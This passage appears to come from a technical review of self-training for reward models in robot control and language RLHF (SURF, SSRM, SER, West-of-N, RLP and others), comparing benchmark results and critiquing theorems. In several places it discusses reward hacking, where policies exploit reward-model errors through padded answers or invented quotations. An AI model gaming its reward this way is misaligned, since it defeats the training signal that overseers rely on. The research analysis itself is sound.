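In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reversed the script's labels at random, at five error rates up to 30%. Averaged over the five rates, with ten runs at each, SURF did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks.

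| Task | PEBBLE | SURF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walker (return) | 692 | 211 |
| Cheetah (return) | 605 | 341 |
| Quadruped (return) | 209 | 126 |
| Button Press (success) | 50% | 43% |
| Sweep Into (success) | 19% | 16% |
| Hammer (success) | 26% | 11% |

The differences on the arm tasks are weak evidence because results there varied so much, but the gap on Walker is large. At low error rates, some of the label-saving methods still matched or beat PEBBLE.

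Randomly reversing labels is probably too simple a model of human error. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested mistakes that depend on the behavior, such as confusing similar segments. On Cheetah, SURF was often the worst of four methods. They suggest a plausible explanation, which is that SURF amplifies the teacher's errors when it labels new pairs. This fits with confirmation bias.

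The kind of error can matter as much as the rate. Li and colleagues also used a small vision-language model, which interprets images and text, as the teacher for a pole-balancing task. The model got 46% of the labels wrong, mostly on images that looked alike. The policy still learned, reaching a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random.

A model's own labels can also help when the teacher is unreliable. Cheng and colleagues' RIME discards human labels that fit the reward model badly and reverses those the model gives a probability below 0.001, so a reversed label is in effect a pseudo-label with a confidence above 0.999. With 30% of labels wrong, adding the reversals raised success on Button Press from 51% to 80%. Unlike SURF, RIME labels only pairs the teacher has already judged, so its own labels can't outnumber the teacher's.

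The scripted teacher in the RIME experiments was wrong at most 30% of the time, but human error rates can be higher. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to judge a one-legged robot learning backflips. The students' labels disagreed with an expert-designed reward nearly 40% of the time. RIME learned the task from 100 of these labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE, but the comparison didn't include SURF.

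### Successors

Some later methods need fewer labels because they choose better questions for the teacher. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. DUO looks for varied pairs on which reward models' predictions differ strongly, and DAPPER compares behavior from different policies. *LEASE* is closer to SURF but works offline, from a fixed record of past behavior. It trains a model of how the environment responds to actions, uses that model to generate new segments, and labels them with the reward model.

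Other methods take the extra labels from a different model. *Preference VLM* (2025) combines human labels with labels from a vision-language model. It matched or exceeded PEBBLE on five robot-arm tasks with half as many human labels.

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) label pairs of segments by visual similarity. Their method, VOTP, represents each segment using a model pretrained on videos of everyday human activity. It then matches unlabeled segments to labeled ones through optimal transport, a technique for pairing two sets at the lowest total distance. In each unlabeled pair, the preferred segment is the one that better matches those humans preferred.

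For example, suppose VOTP matches two new segments, A and B, against one labeled pair. The matching gives A a weight of 0.4 with the winner and 0.1 with the loser, and gives B the reverse. The score in favor of A is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15, or 0.6 after VOTP rescales it to a maximum of 1. VOTP keeps the label if the score passes a threshold, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in the simulated tests.

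Luu and colleagues compared VOTP with SURF offline, using 10 labeled pairs per task. They also trained policies with every reward set to zero. The table shows success rates for the arm tasks and normalized scores for locomotion. "Replay" data come from a partly trained policy's buffer, and "expert" data mix expert and partly trained behavior.

| Task | Zero reward | 10 labels only | SURF | VOTP | True reward |
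| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door Open | 59.6 | 36.8 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| Drawer Open | 61.0 | 36.0 | 57.6 | 71.2 | 83.2 |
| Plate Slide | 38.4 | 15.2 | 23.2 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| Sweep Into | 46.6 | 36.0 | 40.8 | 57.6 | 65.6 |
| Hopper, replay | 28.0 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Hopper, expert | 53.6 | 89.1 | 65.5 | 105.7 | 104.5 |
| Walker, replay | 19.4 | 32.4 | 64.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 |
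| Walker, expert | 100.7 | 103.4 | 103.2 | 108.1 | 109.9 |

SURF did better than the 10 labels alone in all four arm tasks, but in three of them it still did worse than training with no reward at all. Training without a reward can work because the offline algorithm stays close to the recorded behavior, which is often fairly good. SURF lowered the score on both Hopper datasets. Luu and colleagues think the likely cause is confirmation bias in a reward model that had learned from too few labels. The largest percentage drop was on the replay version of Hopper, the only task in the table with human labels.

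VOTP's pseudo-labels were at least 90% accurate on six of the seven tasks with scripted labels, but only 67% on the seventh, Sweep Into. Replacing the script with human teachers lowered its average performance slightly, from 78.6 to 75.5.

A real robot arm trained using VOTP with 5 human labels lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 of 10 without pseudo-labels. The reward model trained on the human labels alone had given high rewards to part of a failed attempt, an error VOTP's model avoided. But the recorded behavior in these tests never changed in response to the reward model, so the tests don't show whether visual similarity would still give correct labels for a policy trained to maximize that model's rewards.

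## How is a language reward model trained on its own labels for existing responses?

In simulated control, the unlabeled pairs come from the policy's own behavior. Most methods for language reward models instead use a fixed pool of prompts and responses from public datasets. Many of these datasets already include preference labels, so researchers can hide most of the labels, have the reward model predict them, and compare the resulting model with one trained on all the real labels.

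### Three rounds on a fixed pool

Semi-supervised reward modeling (SSRM), a method from He and colleagues, accepts pseudo-labels with a confidence of at least 0.8. Its two larger reward models are language models that read a prompt with both responses and output "A" or "B", so they don't score each response separately. The confidence is the probability of the output letter.

The two models are Llama3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, and Gemma-2B, with 2 billion. Their data came from eight preference datasets totaling about 700,000 pairs. Llama3-8B first trained on a sixteenth of the labels and Gemma-2B on a quarter. Each then labeled the remaining pairs in three rounds. A third model, PairRM, has 0.4 billion parameters and could already predict preferences. It received no new human labels and used a separate pool of 990,000 pairs.

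The published pseudocode passes the updated model from one round to the next. In the experiments, however, every round restarted from the original model, because a second pass of training tends to cause overfitting. A restarted model doesn't yet predict the pseudo-labels confidently, so it can learn from them much as it would from human labels. Errors from earlier rounds can affect it only through those labels.

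He et al. tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers in four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). The table shows the models' average accuracy; random guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
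| PairRM | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | – |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap to full supervision for Llama3-8B and 76% for Gemma-2B. For Llama3-8B, the share of unlabeled pairs accepted rose along with accuracy, from about 8% in the first round to 38% in the second and 47% in the third, when pseudo-labels made up 88% of the training data. For Gemma-2B, the share leveled off at about 44% in the second round, and accuracy barely rose after that.

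The averages don't show some large changes in individual categories. PairRM's accuracy on Safety rose from 39.8% to 88.9%, but on Chat Hard it fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, after dropping to 38.4% in the second round. He and colleagues attribute the fall to answer length. Correct answers tend to be long in Chat and short in Chat Hard, so a small model that improves on one may get worse on the other.

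That explanation fits Gemma-2B fairly well. Its Chat Hard accuracy had already fallen from 50.0% to 36.0% after training on a quarter of the labels, and was only 37.5% after training on all of them. PairRM is more worrying because it saw no new human labels, so its fall must have come from training on its own labels. If length is the cause, self-training strengthened a bias that PairRM already had, while raising its Chat accuracy by only 1.3 points. But a fall isn't inevitable, since Llama3-8B's Chat Hard accuracy rose from 40.8% to 59.2%.

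### Was the extra confidence earned?

Hard pseudo-labels raise a model's confidence even when the labels are wrong, so He and colleagues checked whether Gemma-2B had simply become more confident in its mistakes. They plotted calibration curves, which group pairs by predicted probability and show how often the predictions in each group were right. In a well-calibrated model, predictions with a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

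Before self-training, Gemma-2B was underconfident, especially at probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. After three rounds, it was better calibrated. The probability it gave to the true label, initially around 0.5 for most pairs, had also risen. He et al. conclude that the higher confidence reflected better predictions.

That conclusion seems right for this pool. If many of the accepted labels had been wrong, training on them would probably have left the model overconfident. But it also helped that the model started out underconfident. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the pairs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Raising its confidence to 0.9 makes it better calibrated, but the same increase would make its calibration worse if it were right on only 70% of them.

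Calibration is also an average over a particular set of pairs. Suppose a reward model has a confidence of 0.95 on each of 1,000 pairs. It wrongly prefers a padded answer in 20 of them and is right on 97% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, so it looks calibrated even though it gets every padded pair wrong. If a policy learns to pad its answers until half the pairs are like those 20, accuracy falls to about 49% while confidence stays at 0.95.

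This could not happen in SSRM's experiments, because the responses did not come from a policy trained against the reward model. For Llama3-8B and Gemma-2B, the unlabeled pairs came from the same datasets as the labeled ones. After three rounds, Gemma-2B was right on only 35.7% of the Chat Hard comparisons, which shows that a reward model can be well calibrated on average and still have a systematic weakness.

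He and colleagues trained a policy on the improved labels using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without having a reward model score new outputs. The untrained policy scored 1.41 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades responses. Labels from the reward model before self-training raised this to 1.76, and labels from the self-trained one raised it to 2.29. However, the policy learned from fixed responses, so it had no opportunity to search for outputs that the reward model overrated.

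### Scoring answers one at a time

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, score each answer separately. Their method, SER, starts with 15% of the labels. The logistic function turns each score into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which SER treats as the probability that the answer is good. In every round, it then chooses new training pairs by these rules:

1. Look for pairs in which one answer has $p$ above 0.55 and the other has $p$ below 0.45. If there are enough of them, train on these.
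2. Otherwise, look for pairs in which the two values differ by at least 0.3, even if both answers seem good or both seem bad. If there are enough, train on pairs with a large difference.
3. Otherwise, stop.

"Enough" meant 600 on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Huang and colleagues regard the first rule as the easier task of separating good answers from bad ones, and the second as the harder task of separating answers of similar quality. They call the model's current stage its learning status.

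The thresholds don't quite match this description. Two answers with values of 0.56 and 0.44 pass the first rule, although the Bradley-Terry formula gives a confidence of only 0.62, well below SSRM's threshold. Values of 0.80 and 0.50 pass only the second rule but give a confidence of 0.80, so the supposedly harder pair gets the higher confidence.

SER trains on the selected pairs with a different loss:

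$$L = \max\big(0,\; \Delta - (p_w - p_l)\big)$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the values for the preferred and rejected answers, and $\Delta$ is the amount by which $p_w$ should exceed $p_l$. The loss pushes the two values apart with constant force until their difference reaches $\Delta$, and then stops. A pseudo-label can therefore keep changing a model that already agrees with it, as long as the difference is below $\Delta$.

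But the loss depends only on the difference between the two values, while the first rule depends on their level. Values of 0.60 and 0.40 pass the first rule, but 0.75 and 0.55 fail both rules, even though the difference and the loss are the same. Whether an answer counts as "good" may therefore depend partly on an arbitrary shift in the scores. Xu and colleagues address this by centering the scores of each pair.

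The stopping rule checks whether the model still finds enough confident pairs, but not whether its labels are correct, so a model that grows more confident in its mistakes could go on training. SER also adds each round's pairs to those from earlier rounds, so an early mistake can stay in the training set. SSRM can correct early mistakes because it relabels the whole pool every round.

#### Results for SER

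Huang and colleagues tested SER with three models on four datasets. Averaged over the 12 combinations, SER was 7.9 percentage points more accurate than training on 15% of the labels and 0.3 points less accurate than training on all the labels. It outperformed training on all the labels in five combinations. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B.

| Dataset | 15% of labels | With SER | All labels |
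| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 56.9 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| Summaries | 58.0 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Stack Overflow | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.0 |

In the last row, oddly, using all the human labels did no better than using 15% of them, so a lack of labels can't have limited the first model. Some of SER's benefit there may come from the loss, the filter or the additional training.

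Accuracy rose most in the first round, by 4.5 points on average, and least in the second. One model, Llama2-13B, got worse on UltraFeedback in that round. Accuracy rose again in the third, when SER switched to its second rule. Unlike PairRM, all three models trained on UltraFeedback improved on Chat Hard, and Llama3-8B went from 44.1% to 58.2%.

Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, provided that the model starts above 50% and more than half of its confident predictions are correct. These conditions look too weak, because a model with 80% accuracy has no obvious reason to improve by training on labels that are 51% correct. The fall for Llama2-13B also shows that steady improvement isn't guaranteed in practice. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs a rigorous theoretical analysis.

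SER used its reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning, which gives a policy more opportunity than DPO does to exploit the reward model's errors. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses on MT-Bench. The Llama3-8B policy trained with SER won 116 comparisons against the model it started from, lost 92 and tied 112. Against a policy whose reward model was trained on all the human labels, it won 96 and lost 114.

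These comparisons leave out the most useful baseline, a policy trained with the 15% reward model, so the win over the starting model could come from reinforcement learning in general. Huang and colleagues also plot the proxy reward during training but no gold reward, so the curves can't show overoptimization.

### Adding written reasons

A preference label identifies only the preferred response, so *GRAM-R²* adds a written rationale to each label. Its generative reward model writes an analysis of the two responses before choosing one.

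The rationales come from a separate, larger language model with 14 billion parameters. It trained on 40,500 human comparisons that included written feedback. Given a pair and its label, this model writes a justification for the label. It writes four versions, and a formula selects one:

$$\text{Score} = -\frac{\log P(\text{rationale} \mid \text{pair, label})}{\log P(\text{rationale})}$$

The formula favors rationales that fit this particular pair over generic ones. In an invented example, a specific rationale has a log probability of −50 given the pair and −100 without it, so it scores −0.5. A generic rationale with log probabilities of −40 and −50 scores −0.8. The specific rationale scores higher, even though the generic one is more probable given the pair.

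Training begins with a million pairs from public preference datasets, some labeled by people and some by language models. The separate model adds rationales to these pairs. In each of the three rounds of self-training that follow, the reward model labels 750,000 new examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and only the 500,000 most confident labels are kept. (*ConsistRM*, another generative method, relies on agreement between rounds instead.) Finally, the reward model trains on the human comparisons with written feedback.

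The table shows what each part contributed to accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences between responses.

| Training data | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Existing labels only | 79.2 |
| With pseudo-labels but no rationales | 80.4 |
| With pseudo-labels and the reward model's own rationales | 84.1 |
| With pseudo-labels and the separate model's rationales | 85.7 |

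Pseudo-labels without rationales added only 1.2 points, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning. The reward model also learned to reason on the million labeled pairs and could then reason during the test, so the increase from 80.4 to 84.1 doesn't isolate the benefit of better pseudo-labels. The last 1.6 points are a cleaner measure of what the separate model's rationales add to self-training.

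Rationales probably help because they give the reward model much more to learn from than the label alone. A reward model that already predicts the label may still learn from a rationale it would not have written. The rationales also bring in outside information, since the separate model that writes them is larger and learned from human feedback.

The separate model sees the label before it writes a rationale and will justify even a wrong label, so the rationale does not show that the label is correct. *GRAM-R²* filters out rationales that are too long or have the wrong format, but a fluent rationale for preferring a padded answer would pass. Training on that rationale could teach the reward model both its own mistake and a reason for it.

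*GRAM-R²* also includes a reinforcement learning test that used a second reward model in place of human judgment. The second model's scores kept rising for the policy trained with *GRAM-R²* but soon declined for policies trained with the baseline reward models. This result is more relevant to exploits than benchmark accuracy is. However, the test had no version without pseudo-labels or without rationales, so it can't show whether self-training made the difference.

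### Label savings and their limits

With a sixteenth of the labels, SSRM brought Llama3-8B to 84.2%, close to full supervision. Without self-training, the model reached 83.7% with a quarter of the labels. Self-training was therefore worth about four times as many labels, which is a large saving but smaller than the comparison with full supervision suggests. He et al. chose a sixteenth because a quarter left so little room for improvement.

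Pseudo-labels seem to help most when human labels are scarce, as in SURF's experiments with simulated robots. In *GRAM-R²*, which began with a million labeled pairs, pseudo-labels added little without rationales. With SER, Huang and colleagues did reach 71.8% on HH-RLHF using 60% of the human labels, compared with 70.5% using all of them. But they don't report a result for the same 60% without self-training, so it is unclear how much self-training contributed.

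Reward models can also improve on benchmarks without preference labels. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* builds training pairs from the beginnings and continuations of web documents. Training on 11 million tokens of mostly mathematical text, with no human annotation, raised average accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by up to 7.7 points. A gain after self-training may likewise come partly from further training on relevant text.

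These accuracy figures do not measure resistance to exploits. The responses in both the test pairs and the training pools existed before any policy trained against the reward model, so exploits that no policy has yet discovered will be rare or absent in both.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) shows that a reward model's accuracy can reveal little about how well it works for training a policy. It used a policy's own outputs to build training data against exploits the policy had already found, which is more targeted than anything a fixed pool can offer, and trained a new reward model on that data. The old and new reward models had similar accuracy on the test set. But when a policy trained against the new one, its reward kept rising while its results on MindEval, a separate benchmark, improved and then declined. Most of the exploits in this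 second run were different from those in the first.

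## What happens when the best and worst of N samples become the training pair?

Unlike SSRM and SER, West-of-N trains on new policy samples. For each prompt, Pace and colleagues keep only the two samples that the base model ranks highest and lowest. This should make the labels more reliable, but it also selects outputs with unusual scores, some of which are unusual because they are wrong.

### Building a pair

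In the main experiments, the policy summarizes Reddit posts. The policy and the reward models each have 11 billion parameters.

1. Train the base model, which compares summaries in pairs, on half of the human comparisons.
2. For each post in the other half of the data, ignore the human label and sample 64 summaries from the policy.
3. Run an elimination tournament. The base model compares 32 random pairs, then compares winners with winners until one is left, and losers with losers until one is left.
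4. Optionally, discard pairs with low confidence or pairs whose summaries the policy was unlikely to produce. Performance on validation data determines the cutoffs.
5. Train the student, which scores one summary at a time, on equal numbers of human pairs and best-versus-worst pairs.

The tournament takes 94 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 2,016. It can miss the true best and worst samples, because a model that compares pairs may rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The outcome then depends on the random first-round pairings.

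Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored samples can make the preference label more reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward model's score is the sum of true quality and a random error, both normally distributed with the same spread. The model then ranks two random samples correctly 75% of the time. It ranks the highest- and lowest-scored of 64 samples correctly about 99.9% of the time, because error alone is very unlikely to produce such a large gap.

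### What the choice of pair contributed

Pace and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the pair. The win rate below is how often the sample the student scored highest out of 64 beat a single ordinary sample, as judged by a separate model trained on held-out human comparisons.

| Training data | Accuracy on human pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the human labels | 70.9 | 85.2 |
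| With two random samples per prompt | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| With best against random | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| With best against worst | 72.5 | 90.4 |
| All the human labels | 71.6 | 89.7 |

Plain self-training made the student slightly worse, while training on best-versus-worst pairs improved it more than adding the other half of the human labels did. However, the comparison doesn't include random pairs filtered by confidence, as in SSRM, so it doesn't show that picking the best and worst samples works better than filtering by confidence.

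The result for best against random is odd. Those labels should be correct more often than labels for two random samples, yet accuracy on human pairs was the lowest in the table. Label accuracy probably isn't all that matters, although some of these differences may be noise. (In another table, the win rate for the first row is 86.1.)

The student's 72.5% also equals the accuracy of the base model, which has the advantage of receiving both summaries at once. So most of the 1.6-point gain could come from the student matching a better judge. On a dataset of harmless dialogue, however, the student slightly exceeded the base model, at 72.3% against 71.4%.

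West-of-N helped more when the base model was better. It added 1.6 points to the model trained on human labels, 1.3 points to one trained on a language model's labels, and 0.8 points to a weak one trained on summaries written to be good or bad.

As N rose from 2 to 64, the student improved, and more of the labels matched GPT-4's. Both filters helped a little more. Keeping the most confident pairs improved accuracy and best-of-64 selection, while dropping the least likely summaries mainly improved selection.

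#### After reinforcement learning

The policy trained with West-of-N beat the original policy in 85.1% of comparisons, according to the separate judge. The figure was 82.2% with half the human labels and 83.2% with all of them. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 70.9%, 69.2% and 70.6%, respectively.

These differences are small. Each win rate comes from about 1,000 comparisons, so a rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The GPT-4 results are therefore consistent with no effect, and the evidence from best-of-64 selection is stronger. Pace and colleagues also tested only the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, so we can't tell whether gold reward had already peaked by then.

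#### A second round

Pace and colleagues then repeated the procedure, using the student as the new base model and sampling from the policy after reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human pairs | Win rate, separate judge | Win rate, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels only | 70.9 | 86.1 | 72.8 |
| After one round | 72.5 | 90.4 | 75.0 |
| After two rounds | 71.5 | 91.2 | 80.8 |

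In the second round, accuracy on human pairs fell by a point while selection among policy samples improved. Pace and colleagues plausibly attribute the improvement to training on the policy's own outputs, since other models had written the summaries in the human pairs.

But the improvement is 0.8 points according to one judge and 5.8 according to the other. Also, the 64 samples in this test came from the policy before reinforcement learning. The second-round student got better at choosing among the original policy's outputs, so the test doesn't show how well it ranks outputs from the optimized policy it learned from.

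### The theorem and its premises

Pace and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let $P_\theta$ be the base model's probability that one output is better than another, and $P^*$ the true probability. Suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every prompt and pair. Let $b$ and $w$ be the pair with the highest $P_\theta$ among all possible outputs, the pair that West-of-N approaches as N grows. Then the label on this pair is correct with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$.

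For any other pair $y$ and $y'$, the proof runs

$$P^*(b \succ w) \;\ge\; P_\theta(b \succ w) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P_\theta(y \succ y') - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P^*(y \succ y') - 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because no pair has a higher $P_\theta$ than $b$ and $w$. If the true preference between $y$ and $y'$ is certain, so that $P^*(y \succ y') = 1$, then with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the label is correct with probability at least 0.9.

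The last step assumes that such a certain pair exists. If even the clearest pair would split people 80 to 20, the bound falls to $0.8 - 2\varepsilon$. This assumption isn't needed, because the first inequality already gives a bound of the model's confidence minus $\varepsilon$. That bound holds for any pair, extreme or not, so the main question is how large $\varepsilon$ is.

The theorem is fragile here because $\varepsilon$ has to cover the worst error on any pair. Suppose one possible summary contains an invented quotation. People would prefer it to a plain summary only 2% of the time, but the base model gives it a probability of 0.97. Then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.95 and the guaranteed probability is −0.9, which is no guarantee, even if the base model is right about every other summary. A search for the highest $P_\theta$ also tends to find this kind of output if the policy can produce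 it.

#### Average errors instead of worst errors

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) assume a limit on the reward model's average error, which is easier to believe. They measure this error as the share of random pairs of policy samples that the reward model ranks incorrectly. Choosing the best of N samples makes any output at most N times as likely as under ordinary sampling, so selection can multiply the error by up to N. An error rate of 1% could become 64% at N = 64.

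A best-versus-worst pair can do even worse, because it is selected from all the pairs in the set. With a 1% error rate, the model misranks an average of about 20 of the 2,016 pairs in a set of 64 samples, and the selected pair could be one of them despite the low average error rate.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the reward model's average error is small, but best-of-N can select the sample with the lowest true reward when N is large.

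### No reward hacking up to N = 64

Pace and colleagues did not run into these worst cases. They note that a large N could in principle "hack" the base model and make the labels worse, but they saw no such decline up to N = 64, the largest value they considered practical. If the problem does appear, they suggest measuring the base model's uncertainty with an ensemble.

The finding is useful but narrow. The samples came from the policy before reinforcement learning, so there was no reason to expect exploits to be common. An exploit that the policy produces once in 10,000 samples would appear in fewer than 1% of sets of 64. GPT-4 judged the labels, so any error it shares with the base model would not be counted.

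Steady improvement up to N = 64 is also weak evidence about what happens at larger N. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. As N grows, whether the top-scoring answer is correct depends on which group has more answers at the very top of the score range. If the scores of incorrect answers vary enough, an incorrect answer eventually gets the top score, even though correct ones score higher on average.

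Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and the reward model's scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect ones. The top-scored answer is then correct about 64% of the time at N = 8, 50% at N = 64 and 31% at N = 400. The reward model prefers the correct answer in 71% of pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect answer, so its pairwise accuracy would not reveal this decline.

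### What extreme pairs leave out

Even with perfect labels, extremes have a cost. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study reward models trained on best-of-N pairs when an error-free judge picks the extremes. Their cleanest result covers a variant in which the worst output comes from a separate set of N samples. With unlimited data, and if no single output is very likely, the student's score for an output is approximately

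$$r = (N-1)\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

plus a constant, where $q$ is the share of the policy's outputs that are worse. The ranking is correct, but the margins grow with N. For outputs at the 60th and 40th percentiles, the margin is 0.81 at N = 2 and 51 at N = 64. A real student would not reach margins that large. Still, its confidence will partly reflect the N that someone chose, which matters if it later uses that confidence to accept new pseudo-labels.

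Wider margins make the ranking easier to learn from few pairs, but a larger N covers fewer kinds of comparison. At N = 64, the best sample is on average at about the 98th percentile and the worst at about the 2nd, so a training pair rarely contains two outputs of middling or high quality. Reinforcement learning depends on such comparisons, because as the policy improves, the reward model has to rank its good outputs against each other.

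In a synthetic test, a larger N gave higher accuracy when training pairs were scarce. From 8,192 pairs onward, N = 2 was at least as good as larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. Pukdee and colleagues then tested real responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an existing reward model as the judge. A larger N again helped when pairs were scarce, but it never reduced accuracy. About 2,000 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,000 pairs at N = 2, but the N = 2 pairs needed half as many generated responses.

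They conclude that a small N is better when labels are cheap. Pseudo-labels are among the cheapest labels, yet N = 2 made Pace and colleagues' student model worse, probably because the base model mislabeled too many pairs. Two random samples would make an informative pair if the base model labeled them without error. So the best N for self-training should depend on the base model's accuracy as well as on the number of pairs.

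The policy's distribution also affects the training pairs. Pukdee and colleagues show that the margin between two outputs grows faster with N when more of the policy's outputs fall between them in quality. On a safety dataset, sampling more low-scored responses improved the student, while sampling more high-scored ones made it substantially worse. They attribute this to mediocre responses, which separate harmful outputs from acceptable ones. A policy that has stopped producing mediocre responses may therefore supply worse pairs for teaching that distinction.

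### Larger N in direct preference optimization

The tests at the largest N come from DPO, where the pairs train the policy itself. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 400 responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them with an existing reward model. Training on the highest- and lowest-scored responses gave a length-adjusted win rate of 45.2% at N = 5 and 46.9% at N = 20, but only 43.0% at N = 60 and 42.0% at N = 400.

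They also tried other pairs from the same 400 responses. The positions below are in standard deviations (SD) from the average score for the prompt.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | Lowest | 42.0 |
| Highest | 2 SD below average | 49.1 |
| Highest | Average | 48.2 |
| Highest | 2 SD above average | 28.4 |
| 2 SD above average | Lowest | 39.4 |
| 2 SD above average | 2 SD below average | 50.7 |

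Replacing only the lowest-scoring response raised the win rate by 7 points, and replacing the highest-scoring one as well added less than 2, so most of the damage in this experiment came from the lowest-scoring response. If the main problem had been exploits among the high-scoring responses, replacing the highest one would probably have produced the larger gain.

Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting, which is consistent with the highest-lowest pairs producing the lowest training loss but not the best policy. They also argue that a very large score gap saturates the loss and leaves little to learn. This is less convincing because DPO computes its loss from the policy's own probabilities, not the reward model's scores, and the loss starts out the same for every pair. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 400 responses is broken in some obvious way, so the policy learns to avoid rare failures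 instead of common weaknesses. This would match the missing middle comparisons in Pukdee and colleagues' theory.

A practical remedy is to pair the highest-scoring of all N samples, as the preferred response, with the lowest-scoring of 5 random samples, as the rejected one. With these pairs, results on four models improved as N rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for one model between 100 and 200. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 5 is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so a moderately bad rejected response seems to be enough.

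The size of the decline is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues reported 45.2% with 5 samples, but an earlier group using the same recipe and number of samples had reported 48.2%. That 3-point gap is about as large as the fall between N = 5 and N = 400. The 7-point gain from changing the rejected response is harder to dismiss because it is more than twice that gap.

Sriraman and Block's theory similarly suggests choosing at random from the top $1/M$ of samples instead of taking the highest-scored one. Selection can then multiply the reward model's average error by at most $M$, however many samples the policy generates. A response 2 standard deviations above average is near the edge of the top 2%, and in Xiao and colleagues' best pair, using such a response worked slightly better than using the highest-scored one.

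Other DPO studies seem to disagree about how much the gap matters. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, calls high contrast between the two responses critical. Using better models to generate the responses brought no improvement until the developers also paid attention to the gap. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that changing the rejected response while keeping the preferred one fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, and concluded that the quality of the preferred response matters most. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), win rates stayed between 43.9% and 46.0% for 1 to 7 samples per prompt, with no trend, although the number of training pairs also changed.

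Xiao and colleagues' table is consistent with most of this. A very small gap between the chosen and rejected responses was disastrous, a wide range of moderate gaps worked about equally well, and at the large end only the most extreme rejected responses did harm.

These results may only partly carry over to reward models. DPO teaches a policy to produce something like the preferred response, while a reward model has to score bad outputs as well as good ones and might learn something from a broken output. None of these DPO experiments used a reward model trained on its own labels, and Pace and colleagues stopped at N = 64.

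## Can the reward model be retrained while the policy is being optimized?

Ziegler and colleagues kept their reward model up to date with new human comparisons. West-of-N doesn't need new human comparisons, but it mostly labels samples generated before reinforcement learning.

Three other methods label samples from a policy that has already changed, or is still changing, without new human labels. They differ in how they judge which outputs are better. RLP prefers the answer that most of the policy's samples agree on. Mutual-Taught prefers the newer policy's output to the older policy's. SAVE compares each output's score with the reward model's predicted score for a typical output to that prompt.

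### Agreement between samples

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, start from a reward model and policy that have been through an ordinary round of RLHF. Their method, RLP, then makes new pairs from the trained policy's outputs:

1. Sample 10 outputs for each unlabeled prompt.
2. Group the outputs by meaning. Two outputs belong together if a small language model predicts that each implies the other.
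3. Discard the prompt if the largest group contains fewer than half of the outputs.
4. Take the highest-scoring output in the largest group as the preferred one, and a random output from the other groups as the rejected one.
5. Retrain the reward model on these pairs together with the original preference data, then train a new policy from the original starting point.

Labels here are based on agreement instead of the reward model's confidence, so the rejected output may be the one the reward model scored higher.

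Lang and colleagues tested RLP on a 7-billion-parameter model by comparing its outputs with those of an older OpenAI model on 805 prompts. In the main experiments, a prompted language model replaced human annotators in both training and testing. The win rate was 46.8% with ordinary RLHF and 50.2% with RLP. In a parallel experiment with human annotators, the rates were 55.1% with ordinary RLHF and 57.4% with RLP.

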